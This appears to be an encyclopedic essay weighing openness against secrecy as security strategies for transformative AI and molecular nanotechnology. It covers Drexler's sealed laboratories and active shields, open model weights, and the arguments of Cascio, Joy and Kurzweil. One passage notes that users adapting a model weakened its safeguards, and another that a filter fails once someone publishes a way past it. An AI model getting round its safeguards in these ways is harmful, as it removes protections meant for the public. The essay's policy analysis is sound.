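# Openness or secrecy as a security strategy for transformative AI and nanotechnology

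## What can be open or secret, and who the adversaries are

Openness means making information about a dangerous technology available to anyone. Secrecy means deliberately limiting who has that information, by classifying it, not publishing it or restricting access to it. Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have all had to choose between the two. Since the 1980s, a smaller group of writers has argued over the same choice for transformative AI and molecular nanotechnology, which they expect to become as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

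Those who favour openness argue that when many people know how a technology works, some will find its flaws and prepare defences, while secrecy hides errors and secrets tend to leak. Those who favour secrecy answer that some knowledge helps attackers before anyone can prepare a defence, and that nobody can take back what they have published. Such knowledge poses an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

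### How far the two technologies have come

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree about whether existing systems have reached that point, but the technology is no longer hypothetical. As of late 2026, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) are widely used.

Molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects by positioning molecules precisely, is much further off. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea widely known in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Its central device was the assembler, a molecular machine that would follow a program to build other structures. An assembler that could build more assemblers would also be a replicator, a machine or organism that copies itself.

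Drexler later emphasized factories. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he described a "nanofactory", a machine of desktop size or larger. It would take in simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and build products from data files, much as a 3D printer does. One possible product is another nanofactory. Drexler estimated that if molecules moved through the machine at 10 centimetres a second, one nanometre apart, a single device could carry out about 100 million reactions a second. After cutting that figure by a factor of 100 to be cautious, he estimated that a nanofactory a metre across could make the parts for a second one in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

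Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can. Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and the two men argued in a set of letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley first objected that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. Smalley then argued that position alone is not enough, because pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. To get the right one, an assembler would need something like an enzyme. Enzymes work in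 water, he wrote, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal.

The letters did not settle the matter. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, reviewed the field around 2015 and found no scientific consensus. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but held that nobody could yet predict such a system's error rates or speed. Drexler hoped to start with "soft" devices that assemble themselves in solution from biological molecules, and to use those to build hard, dry factories. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that the soft devices could lead to such factories.

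The most direct evidence now comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, its researchers lower a flat piece of silicon toward a surface on which specially made molecules stand upright, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. When a bond forms, they pull the silicon back, and the carbon pair stays on it. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used this method to place 18 carbon atoms in an X and to build an eight-atom pattern in four steps. Those steps succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps without a mistake.

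The choice of molecule greatly affects reliability. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. This limited them to about five deliberate steps in a row. They then designed a second molecule, chiefly by replacing a single germanium atom with carbon, to pull silicon atoms out instead. It worked in all 163 attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

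Smalley expected the wrong product most of the time, and for these few reactions he was wrong. His other prediction, that the list of reactions that work reliably would be "very, very short", has not really been tested. The company has demonstrated only a handful of reactions, slowly and one at a time. Each device in a nanofactory would need to perform about a million a second, with almost no errors. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on the experiments from the standpoint of cryonics, points out that Drexler never denied the need for many reactions, specialised tools, error correction and automation. Most of that work remains undone. Both sets of results also come from one company, whose team includes Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two long-standing advocates of Drexler's programme.

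### Why writers treat them together

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described both intelligent machines and assemblers that copy themselves as "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called the danger from these technologies and genetic engineering "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He contrasted them with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large programmes. Joy thought that knowledge would be enough to use the new technologies, without large facilities or rare materials, and that self-replication would multiply the damage.

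Joy underestimated what the first machine would take. Training a leading AI model consumes enormous resources, and Drexler expected the first nanofactory to need a long, coordinated engineering effort. Joy's comparison holds much better for the second copy. Anyone can duplicate a trained model as easily as any other file, and a nanofactory, if it worked as Drexler described, would make the next one from common materials, whereas each nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. The argument about AI and nanotechnology focuses so heavily on information because, if designs are easy to copy and the materials are everywhere, controlling information is one of the few controls left. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that governments could probably control access to nanofactories much as they do with nuclear weapons, but that current policy offered no effective way to stop others from developing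 their own.

Each technology could also speed up the other. Drexler estimated that computers built with atomic precision would need roughly a millionth of the power for the same computation, which would make far more AI affordable. AI has already begun to help nanotechnology on a small scale. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules to build materials.

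### What a developer can be open about

"Should AI be open?" is too vague a question to answer, because a developer holds several kinds of information and can publish some without the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, listed six:

- science, meaning algorithms, findings and ideas
- source code, the human-readable instructions of a program
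- data, including the material on which a developer trains a model
- safety techniques, the methods that keep a system from doing harm
- capabilities, meaning what a system can do
- goals, meaning what the organisation intends to do with it

Current AI requires a seventh entry, the weights, which are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The nearest equivalent in nanotechnology would be a design file that a nanofactory could turn directly into a product. No such file is useful yet, so what people can publish or withhold is mostly science and early designs. Much of this is public now. For example, Blue and colleagues describe in detail how to synthesise their second molecule.

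Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. He noted that even the most open laboratory at the time could have gone further by putting webcams in its meeting rooms.

A developer can be open about one part of an AI system and secretive about another. In 2025 Meta released the weights of its most advanced models to the public but, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. These models are still commonly called "open", a label not usually given to models whose developer publishes thorough safety tests but withholds the weights. Özcan and colleagues add that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can use the model but cannot rebuild it.

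The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, sorted the same material into technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. She thought papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from a paper. AI agents that write code have probably made this easier since. Krakovna also pointed out that a developer could publish the part of the code that specifies what an AI system tries to achieve, so that the public could check it, and withhold the part that makes the system good at achieving it. Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and goals but feared that open science and code could intensify a race.

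### Secrecy, encryption, access control and obscurity

Secrecy, encryption, access control, selective access and security through obscurity are different ways to protect a technology, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A company with a powerful AI model that it does not want to share could use any of them. With secrecy, it tells nobody that the model exists. With encryption, it scrambles the file of weights so that only the holder of a key can read it, and the scrambling method can be public as long as the key stays secret. With access control, it lets customers send questions to the model but not download it. With selective access, it gives the model only to users it has vetted. With security through obscurity, it relies on attackers not knowing how a system works, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests only as long as nobody understands it.

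These measures fail in different ways. If someone steals a key, the company can issue a new one to protect whatever the thief has not yet copied. An attacker who works out how to get past the filter can post the method online, and the filter then protects nothing until someone redesigns it. Published weights are the extreme case, because the company cannot recall the copies.

Access control can also limit what a tool can do instead of who holds it. Drexler proposed "restricted" nanofactories that could make only a narrow range of products. He thought that converting one to make weapons would require tools about as dangerous as an unrestricted nanofactory.

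Even a secret that is bound to come out may be worth keeping for a while, because it can give defenders time with a capability before attackers get it. Drexler's plan for the first assemblers relied on this head start.

### Adversaries and harms

Four kinds of harm recur in the debate. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as an attack with a weapon designed with AI or made in a nanofactory. Accidents are unintended harm. Drexler saw little danger of large accidents with nanofactories, because somebody would have to make a dangerous product on purpose. AI gives more cause for worry about accidents. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own needs. Racing causes harm when developers skip precautions to be first. The fourth harm is concentrated power, where one company or government controls a decisive technology and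 nobody else can check what it does.

The people who might cause these harms differ in what they already have. A lone attacker has little money and no laboratory, and relies mostly on what he can read or download. Joy worried above all about such "extreme individuals". Terrorist groups have more people and money, and Open Philanthropy listed cheap mass production of weapons by a small group among the main risks of nanotechnology. Withholding a design or a set of weights can make a real difference against both. Criminals usually want income, not destruction, and they attack repeatedly. Defenders can learn from each attack if the victims tell others what happened, so some openness about these attacks is useful.

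Rival firms and rival states can often rediscover what others hide from them. A firm mostly wants a competing product, so hiding work from it may protect profits more than the public. A state has laboratories and spies, so secrecy is likely to delay it but not stop it. Licence terms seem to do even less. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Secrecy between states is also dangerous because a government that cannot see what its rival has built may assume the worst. The nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix suggested to Open Philanthropy that countries might race for the technology, or that one might use force to keep another from getting it.

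The adversary can also be one's own government or the developer itself. Secrecy cannot keep the technology from people who already have it, and only prevents everyone else from seeing what they do with it. Openness about goals and capabilities protects against these adversaries, and it does not require publishing the weights or the designs.

Whether a release is a good idea can therefore depend on the adversary. Suppose that an AI model can give real help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. The first thing to estimate is the marginal risk of publishing its weights, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do. The release may add a lot for a lone attacker who could never have trained such a model, but save only a few months for a state with its own AI programme. It also helps defenders, since outside researchers can study the model and use it to build protections.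 The offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge is whether publishing it adds more to attackers' power or to defenders' protection, and for help with pathogens it could well favour the attacker. But the release also breaks the developer's monopoly, which may be worth the risk to anyone who fears the developer more than the lone attacker. Krakovna described this split among people concerned with AI safety in 2016: many feared that one company would decide what advanced AI values, and many others feared what strangers would do with published code.

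## Secrecy to buy time: Drexler's plan for the first assemblers

Drexler at first thought he should never tell anyone how nanotechnology could be abused, because he was afraid of giving terrorists ideas. Kolata (2001) reported in the New York Times article *When Science Inadvertently Aids an Enemy* that Drexler soon changed his mind. He reasoned that if he could think of these abuses, others could too, so it was better to help society prepare.

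Drexler's 1986 book describes the dangers openly, but its plan for surviving them relies partly on secrecy. He wanted the public to know about the threat without everyone knowing how to build the first assemblers. An outsider can easily guess that a machine might copy itself out of control, but working out how to build one would take years in the laboratory, and he thought that knowledge was worth hiding.

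### The case for delay

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected dangerous replicators to be far simpler to design than any system that could stop them. A replicator needs only to feed, survive and copy itself, while a defence has to cope with every replicator an intelligent enemy could build, including new kinds. Whoever learns to build assemblers will therefore be able to make dangerous replicators before they can make a defence against them.

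Drexler also assumed that one organisation, which he called the "leading force", would build assemblers first and that others would follow. He hoped the leading force would belong to an alliance of democracies. He did not believe a ban could prevent the development of assemblers. Ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small and useful steps, so negotiators would find no obvious place to draw a line, and inspectors would have little hope of finding microscopic machines. A country that stopped on its own would only let someone else take the lead.

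If all this is right, the leading force must finish a defence before anyone else can build a dangerous replicator. The plan works only if the force's initial lead, plus any delay it can add, is longer than the time it needs to build the defence.

How urgent this is depends on how hard a dangerous replicator would be to build. The Foresight Institute's *Safety Accidents and Abuse*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler and two co-authors, compares a factory replicator running wild to a car that escapes and refuels itself from tree sap. Bacteria can live in the wild because they make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds. A replicator that receives its parts ready-made is simpler and more efficient, so industry would have little reason to build one that could survive in the wild. The chapter concludes that the chief danger is deliberate abuse.

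They did not expect terrorists to be the first abusers, since nerve gas was easier to make and no terrorist had yet made a credible threat to destroy a city with it. That reasoning became less reassuring after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo in 1995. Drexler's first premise holds even if terrorists are not the first abusers, because a determined weapons programme could make the effort to build a wild replicator, and stopping everything such a programme might build would still be harder than building it.

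### Limits on the first machines

The simplest precaution is to work in isolation, with replicators that cannot survive anywhere else. A designer can make a replicator depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, so that any copy that escapes will die. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe how this idea became part of guidelines they helped to draft for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler chaired. The guidelines also recommend replicators that work only while they receive a broadcast signal, built-in expiry dates, and blueprints encrypted so that any copying error scrambles them. These measures protect against accidents, but not against somebody who builds a replicator without them.

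Drexler proposed giving the general public limited assemblers, the forerunners of his restricted nanofactories. These could make houses, cars, computers and toothbrushes very cheaply, but not nuclear weapons or dangerous replicators. Besides being safer, limited assemblers would help buy time, because people who already have cheap goods have less reason to demand unlimited assemblers or to develop their own.

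### Sealed assembler laboratories

Limited assemblers are no use to a scientist who wants to build something new. For such work, Drexler described a sealed assembler laboratory, a thumb-sized grey plastic object that plugs into a computer. The user sees atoms as coloured spheres on the screen and moves a simulated assembler arm with a joystick. Inside the device, a real arm makes the same movements with real molecules, and the computer checks the results and corrects the simulation where necessary.

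The workspace is no wider than a human hair, which still leaves room for millions of assemblers. Around it Drexler put several layers. From the outside in, they are:

- sensors that detect any attempt to remove or puncture them
- a thick shell of diamond composite
- thermal insulation
- a demolition charge of metal and oxidiser, about the size of a peppercorn
- a smaller composite shell
- a second layer of sensors, facing the workspace

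If either set of sensors detects a breach, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and makes the workspace hot enough to melt any substance. The diamond shell contains the pressure. Fine wires through the layers carry information out of the laboratory, but no objects can leave.

Drexler imagined children using these laboratories as construction sets, hobbyists exchanging programs, and engineers testing even "voracious replicators" in complete safety. After a public safety review, the limited assemblers could produce a useful design.

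Letting information out of a sealed laboratory is risky because someone could perfect a dangerous replicator inside and send the design to anybody. The design would be harmless only as long as nobody outside had an unlimited assembler to build it with. The laboratories' safety therefore depends on how long the leading force can keep others from making unlimited assemblers.

### Hiding the route

Drexler suggested that the leading force "burn the bridge" behind it after building the first assembler. Because existing industry handles atoms in bulk, engineers would have to reach that assembler through a series of cruder devices, which Drexler expected to be protein machines. Once assemblers could build better assemblers, the protein machines would be obsolete, and the leading force could destroy their designs or make them thoroughly inaccessible. It might also divide the original project so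 that nobody ever knew more than a small fraction of the whole system.

Hiding knowledge normally slows one's own side as well, because colleagues cannot build on work they cannot read. This form of secrecy would largely avoid that problem, because the leader would hide only what it no longer needed.

Drexler called these measures "no more than delaying tactics" and thought that the desire for power would drive independent efforts until one succeeded. Only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop those efforts indefinitely. He thought such policing would be about as dangerous as the replicators if anything like a modern government controlled it, and he doubted that anyone would keep up a perfect watch forever.

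### Active shields

The delay is meant to allow time to build active shields, automated defences that would fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight bacteria. Drexler preferred them to hiding behind a wall or moving far away, because a single breach would bring disaster and no fixed wall can hold against a large organised attack.

Drexler proposed developing the shields by running both sides of an arms race inside sealed laboratories. Engineers, hackers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems would build replicators and shields and pit them against each other. The most promising shields would then be tested in Earth-like environments in space.

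Drexler admitted that he could not describe such a shield accurately, but he argued that one was possible by analogy with the way cells resist viruses, immune systems resist bacteria, and police resist criminals. In each case the defenders fight on home ground, with stockpiled resources and plenty of allies. But the analogy is not enough to support the plan, because an immune system can fail in millions of individuals without the species dying out, whereas a single failure of the shield could destroy the biosphere.

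Drexler's answer was to give the defenders an enormous advantage. He expected the leading force to use its temporary military superiority to keep opponents from catching up, so that the shields would face only what attackers could gather in secret. He also counted on AI. If automated systems could do engineering a million times faster than people, they would make a million years' worth of progress in one year. The military part of this answer fits badly with the rest of his strategy. He wanted the democracies to look as unthreatening as possible, but a state that forcibly keeps all its rivals behind is a threat to them, whatever it intends.

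### Why so much of the plan is open

The leading force would keep the unlimited assemblers and the route to the first assembler secret. Drexler wanted nearly everything else in the open. Secrecy can buy time, but someone still has to design a shield, and he wanted "the whole of society" to work on that problem. Public experiments would also make independent development less attractive, since a scientist who already has a sealed laboratory would gain little by repeating years of work on proteins.

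Openness also had a diplomatic purpose. Drexler doubted that the democracies could keep a major breakthrough perfectly secret, because too many people would be involved for too many years. The Soviet leadership would hear of the project, suspect a decisive weapon, and perhaps attack while it still could. He therefore wanted the institutions that managed the breakthrough and built the shields to be as open as their mission allowed. He suggested that other countries could inspect key designs and production steps for missile shields without receiving all the technology, since "know-what isn't the same as know-how".

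Inspection works less well for the hidden part, because nobody can confirm that a government has destroyed its last copy of a file. An inspector can, at least in principle, confirm that a shield has no offensive use.

### If there is no single leader

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, doubted that any country would have the lead that Drexler's plan relies on. Developing assemblers early would be very expensive, and the cost would fall steeply as general technology improved, so even an all-out American effort would gain at most a few years. Once assemblers seemed about five years away, Gubrud expected the United States, Japan and Europe to race for them, joined by countries such as Russia, China, India and Israel. Nuclear weapons would protect countries that were behind while they caught up. He thought it most reasonable to expect several states to develop assemblers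 at about the same time.

Rivals this close would be very dangerous to each other. Gubrud considered systems that copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. A country would fall behind by roughly another factor of two with each generation it missed, so a one-hour delay would leave it outnumbered about sixteen to one. Both sides would feel pressure to start building first and then to strike first. Drexler had similarly warned that, in a balance of power, a lag of a single day could be fatal. His figure for automated engineering, a million times human speed, makes this plausible, since one day at that rate is worth about 2,700 years of work.

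Destroying the records does little good in such a race. If three countries are each within a year of building an assembler, the first to succeed can't slow the other two by destroying its records, because they have their own. All three would also have to require sealed laboratories and limited assemblers.

Drexler and his co-authors took this possibility seriously by 1991. In a scenario from the same book, which appears as the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, Japan leads, Europe and the United States race to catch up, and military research goes on in both public and secret programmes. In 1986 Drexler had written that the democracies could not safely give up their lead. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) argued that deep uncertainty about AI makes pursuing global dominance risky and favours "cooperative stability".

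### If the route leaks

Even if the leader kept its secrets perfectly, rivals would know that assemblers were possible once limited ones were on sale. They would also know one general direction to take, because Drexler's first chapter outlines it. The leader could still hide the detailed know-how, such as the exact protein designs.

That know-how has probably become easier to rediscover. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some had little hope of designing proteins soon. Drexler (2024), in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, credits deep learning with breakthroughs in protein engineering that open a path to molecular machinery. If a rival can use AI to produce new designs, destroying the old ones will not delay it for long. Proteins may not be necessary either. In experiments, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies place carbon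 and silicon atoms without them, and they publish their methods.

The Foresight guidelines that Freitas and Merkle list do not include destroying the records, but they keep other parts of the 1986 plan. Under them, developers should encrypt their devices' instructions, guard their designs against unplanned distribution, and share the means of development only with responsible people who accept the guidelines. Access to finished products should be unrestricted unless it threatens global security.

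These ideas also reached the US Congress. In 2003 the House passed a bill that called for a study of possible safety standards, covering self-replicating machines, encryption and the distribution of molecular manufacturing. The final law called for one study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible and another of whether responsible nanotechnology development required standards or guidelines.

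### If the defence takes longer than the delay

In the 1991 chapter, Drexler and his co-authors called protection against new nanoweapons "by far the greatest challenge" they had discussed, and accepted that failure could mean disaster. They hoped to have several decades of peaceful development first, or a few years with help from smart machines. They gave no calculation for either estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one for a defence that nobody can yet describe. If a leader's shields were late, it would have to let its controls lapse or tighten them, and tightening them for long enough would lead to the kind of policing Drexler feared.

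Faster AI could speed up work on the shields, as Drexler hoped, but it could also help a rival rediscover the assembler, so it does not clearly solve this problem. The leader gains only if its AI is better or arrives earlier, and in that case its lead in AI matters more than any protein designs it keeps secret.

Drexler later put less weight on secrecy. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he discussed how relatively weak AI systems could protect the world from stronger ones built six months later. He recommended using the weaker systems to design and deploy physical defences first, on a very large scale, and to restrict the resources available to future adversaries. A brilliant design is much less dangerous if the attacker has almost nothing to build it with. But the defender would have to control those resources around the world, and other countries would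 need a good reason to trust it with that power.

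## The argument that open knowledge protects

Drexler wanted the public to help design defences, but he would have hidden the route to the first assembler for as long as he could. Other writers thought restricting such knowledge was a mistake. The futurist Jamais Cascio made their case in *Open the Future* (2004), much of which is a reply to Bill Joy. Cascio had debated Joy in April 2000, the month Joy's article on "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" appeared.

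Cascio did not number his premises, but his argument needs five:

1. People who want to do harm will get the knowledge, however hard anyone tries to restrict it.
2. Where a danger comes from knowledge, the defence against it does too.
3. People willing to help with defence far outnumber attackers, and they can divide the work.
4. They can find a defence and put it to use in time.
5. Restrictions drive research into government agencies, companies and political movements that nobody outside can check.

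Publishing knowledge does little harm if attackers will get it anyway, and it helps a lot if defenders can use it in time. The fifth premise is that restriction is dangerous in itself, even where it keeps the knowledge from some attackers.

Cascio took his model from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. He thought a crowd of developers who care about a program's reliability would make it harder to attack than a company's programmers, who also have to think about market share and trade secrets. He admitted that terrorists and dictators would use published information to make weapons, but argued that they were already doing so under the existing restrictions, and that openness would at least add millions of people who understood the technology and could help detect and respond to an attack. He also expected companies to find it harder to hide or exaggerate what a technology could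 do once people around the world could read the plans.

He later applied the argument to AI. According to *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he told a San Francisco conference that the development of greater-than-human AI should be open source.

### Cascio's example and his proposals

In early 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was upgrading its air-quality monitoring stations to detect some of the germs that a terrorist might release. Cascio wrote that the computing needed to analyse the samples limited both the number of monitors and the range of germs they could detect. After an alarm, officials would need more time to confirm it, and still more to work out a treatment.

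He proposed sending the data to millions of home computers, in a project he called "CivilDefense@Home". He modeled it on Folding@Home, in which tens of thousands of people lent their computers to simulate how proteins fold. The network would search for more kinds of germs and confirm discoveries sooner. Any biotechnology researcher could then download the data and start on countermeasures, while the government's laboratories did the same.

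This example is much more modest than the argument it illustrates. It makes sensor readings public and distributes calculations across home computers, but it doesn't require anyone to publish how to make a germ. The computers speed up only the steps limited by computing power, not the manufacture of a drug. An attacker could use the public data to learn which germs the monitors miss, or join the network and send back false results. Checking each result on several computers would help against false results, but hiding the monitors' gaps would require keeping some data secret.

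Cascio's practical proposals are moderate too. He wanted to:

- lift the limits that governments had placed on academic publication after the attacks of September 2001
- have public institutions use open-source software, above all for electronic voting
- put the results of publicly funded research in the public domain
- cut back copyright and other intellectual property rules that reward companies long after the innovators have died
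- persuade the developers of powerful technologies to open their research, which he called the critical step

Cascio thought that even half-measures would be better than a clampdown. Open voting software and shorter copyright terms don't give anyone a weapon. Dangerous research is harder to judge, and he gave no rule for deciding which findings, if any, should stay unpublished.

### Open-source nanotechnology

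The sociologist Bryan Bruns had already worked out a more detailed version for nanotechnology. His *Nanotechnology and the Commons* (2000) suggested that open-source methods might speed up the growth of freely available knowledge. A second paper that year, *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development*, addressed safety. When he announced the draft in *Ask Nanodot*, a post on a Foresight Institute website, he wrote that the net effect of open sourcing "would be to enhance safety".

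Bruns assumed that good design could make nanotechnology safe in ordinary use, that nobody could keep it secret for long, and that the world would need defences against nanoweapons. If developers published their designs, outsiders could look for errors and check that a device contained its safety features. But he was more cautious than Cascio about abuse. He accepted that open sourcing might spread the information sooner, enable more people to use it, and make safety features easier to remove.

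Bruns's answer was to publish designs that are hard to convert into weapons. If every available assembler needs an artificial vitamin and takes its instructions from an outside computer, anyone who wants a replicator that can live in the wild has to redesign the machine, which takes skills that few people have. Licences could also require every modified design to keep the safety features. People who ignored the licence would still face the difficulty of the redesign. Bruns added that the redesign would stay difficult only as long as advanced AI was not available. AI agents can now do much of the work of a skilled programmer, so at least the software part is easier than it was in 2000.

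Bruns suggested "different access to different levels." People could freely share the programs that specify what an assembler makes, but the assembler's internal hardware and software would stay closed and would check each program before running it. This is close to Drexler's limited assemblers. For active shields, Bruns proposed a mixture of open and closed systems because it was too early to know which would be safer.

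### Joy's call for relinquishment

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Unlike secrecy, relinquishment leaves no results to leak or steal, because nobody does the research.

Joy saw no realistic alternative because he did not trust defences. He believed that destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. He worried that Drexler's active shield might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, as a malfunctioning immune system attacks the body. He expected shields against engineered organisms and robots to arrive too late, or to be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop.

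Joy's precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. In his account, the first such weapons would take enormous effort to develop, but others could then duplicate them easily, so a country that developed them would be helping terrorists and hostile states. This reasoning applies well to AI weights and nanofactory designs.

It would be hard to verify that everyone had stopped. Companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary commercial reasons, and Joy saw no clear line between their work and weapons research. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and at physical sites, with new legal protection for the companies' intellectual property. He also wanted scientists to report violations, even at great personal sacrifice. These measures would require laboratories to be very open about their work. Joy and Cascio therefore agreed more than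 their debate suggests. Both feared hidden laboratories, but they disagreed about whether everyone should have the technology.

### Kurzweil's middle position

A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998 had helped to alarm Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with him about the dangers but not about giving up whole fields. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it was not a single project but the result of a trend towards smaller devices in every industry. Abandoning biotechnology, he wrote, would mean abandoning treatments for cancer. He also argued that if responsible researchers stopped, terrorists and other less responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

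Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment. His "fine-grained" version would give up only particular products. Much like the Foresight guidelines, it would rule out replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment or that carry their own instructions instead of receiving them by broadcast. Scientists could accept both rules and still publish most of their work.

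Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up with attacks was the computer virus. He estimated that the damage from viruses was less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks. Kurzweil (2004) argued in his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* that this was because the necessary knowledge was "widely available to responsible practitioners". That reason is compatible with informing only professionals, whereas Cascio wanted to inform everyone. Kurzweil also called the contest between attack and defence a race, and warned that each protection works only against attackers up to a certain level of sophistication.

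### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy took the same side. US government and university scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the government had put its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, a New York Times opinion piece, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish". They argued that publishing the genome was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because a bomb also requires rare materials and would probably kill fewer people. The Foresight Institute connected the article to nanotechnology, reporting it under the title *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication*.

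The case for publication was much like Cascio's. Supporters said the work could help scientists around the world detect future pandemics and defend against them. The journal *Science*, which published the research, had required that the full genome be released, although its editors acknowledged the concern about terrorists.

Kurzweil and Joy suggested publishing particular insights, such as which mutation might help to explain the virus's severity, and sharing the complete genome only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances. They also called for international agreements to limit the publication of such genomes. This one was already public, and they admitted that asking to "un-publish" it was like trying to get horses back into the barn.

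Kurzweil had written only the year before that restricting knowledge about computer viruses would have made the world less stable. The two positions are compatible if openness is a good general policy with exceptions for complete recipes that are easy to use and hard to defend against. But such exceptions are a serious problem for Cascio's argument, which has no obvious place for them. If, as he argues, attackers get everything anyway and defenders need to see it, the genome should be public too. Whether the scientists were right to publish depends on how much the genome helped attackers and defenders, as with other decisions about pathogen research.

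### Weak attackers

Cascio's first premise applies much better to a state, which can probably steal or rediscover a secret, than to a lone attacker. Even if someone hostile eventually gets a design, that may take a long time, and others may never get it. Bruns conceded that openness might increase the number of people able to misuse nanotechnology.

The premise is also not enough to support Cascio's argument, which requires secrets to reach attackers but stay hidden from most of the people who could help with defence. If secrets leaked equally to everyone, defenders would have them too, and restriction would do little harm. Uneven leaks can certainly happen, since thieves ignore rules that university biologists usually obey. But whether the argument holds depends on who the thieves are and how much the official defenders can do without outside help. The history of nuclear weapons and pathogen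 research provides some evidence, because it shows how long restrictions have delayed states and smaller groups.

### Knowledge without the means

The second premise is partly right, because defenders do need to understand a danger, but understanding may not be enough. A software repair is information, so its author can send it to every computer that the attack can reach. A vaccine also needs trials, factories and people to administer it, while an attacker who needs only one small batch of something that spreads by itself has much less to build.

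Nanofactories could reduce this difference. If they worked as Drexler described, defenders could send out a design for a protective device and people could make it on the spot. But attackers could do the same with a weapon, and Drexler expected weapons to be easier to design than defenses.

Some advocates of openness have recognised that physical defence is a separate problem. Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, wanted to extend the principles of open-source security to physical space. The announcement of a conference session on the idea, *Open source security for nanotechnology*, leaves participants to work out the method. Kurzweil and Joy wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses, which suggests they thought defenders lacked money and laboratories as well as information.

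### When one success is enough

Defenders probably outnumber attackers by a huge margin, as the third premise requires. But if a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, that ratio matters less than how many people are able to attack and how likely each is to succeed.

Suppose ten people could build a weapon, and each has an independent 1% chance of using it successfully in a given year. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Then somebody publishes the design. A million volunteers improve the defences so much that each attacker's chance falls to 0.1%, but a thousand people can now try. The chance of at least one success becomes 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If publication had only doubled the number of attackers to twenty, the risk would have fallen to about 2%.

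The figures are invented, but the rule behind them is fairly general. Publication reduces the danger if it cuts each attacker's chance of success by a larger factor than it multiplies the number of attackers. The volunteers matter only if they change that chance. Openness therefore looks best where few extra people would want or be able to use the knowledge, and worst where many would-be attackers lack only the design.

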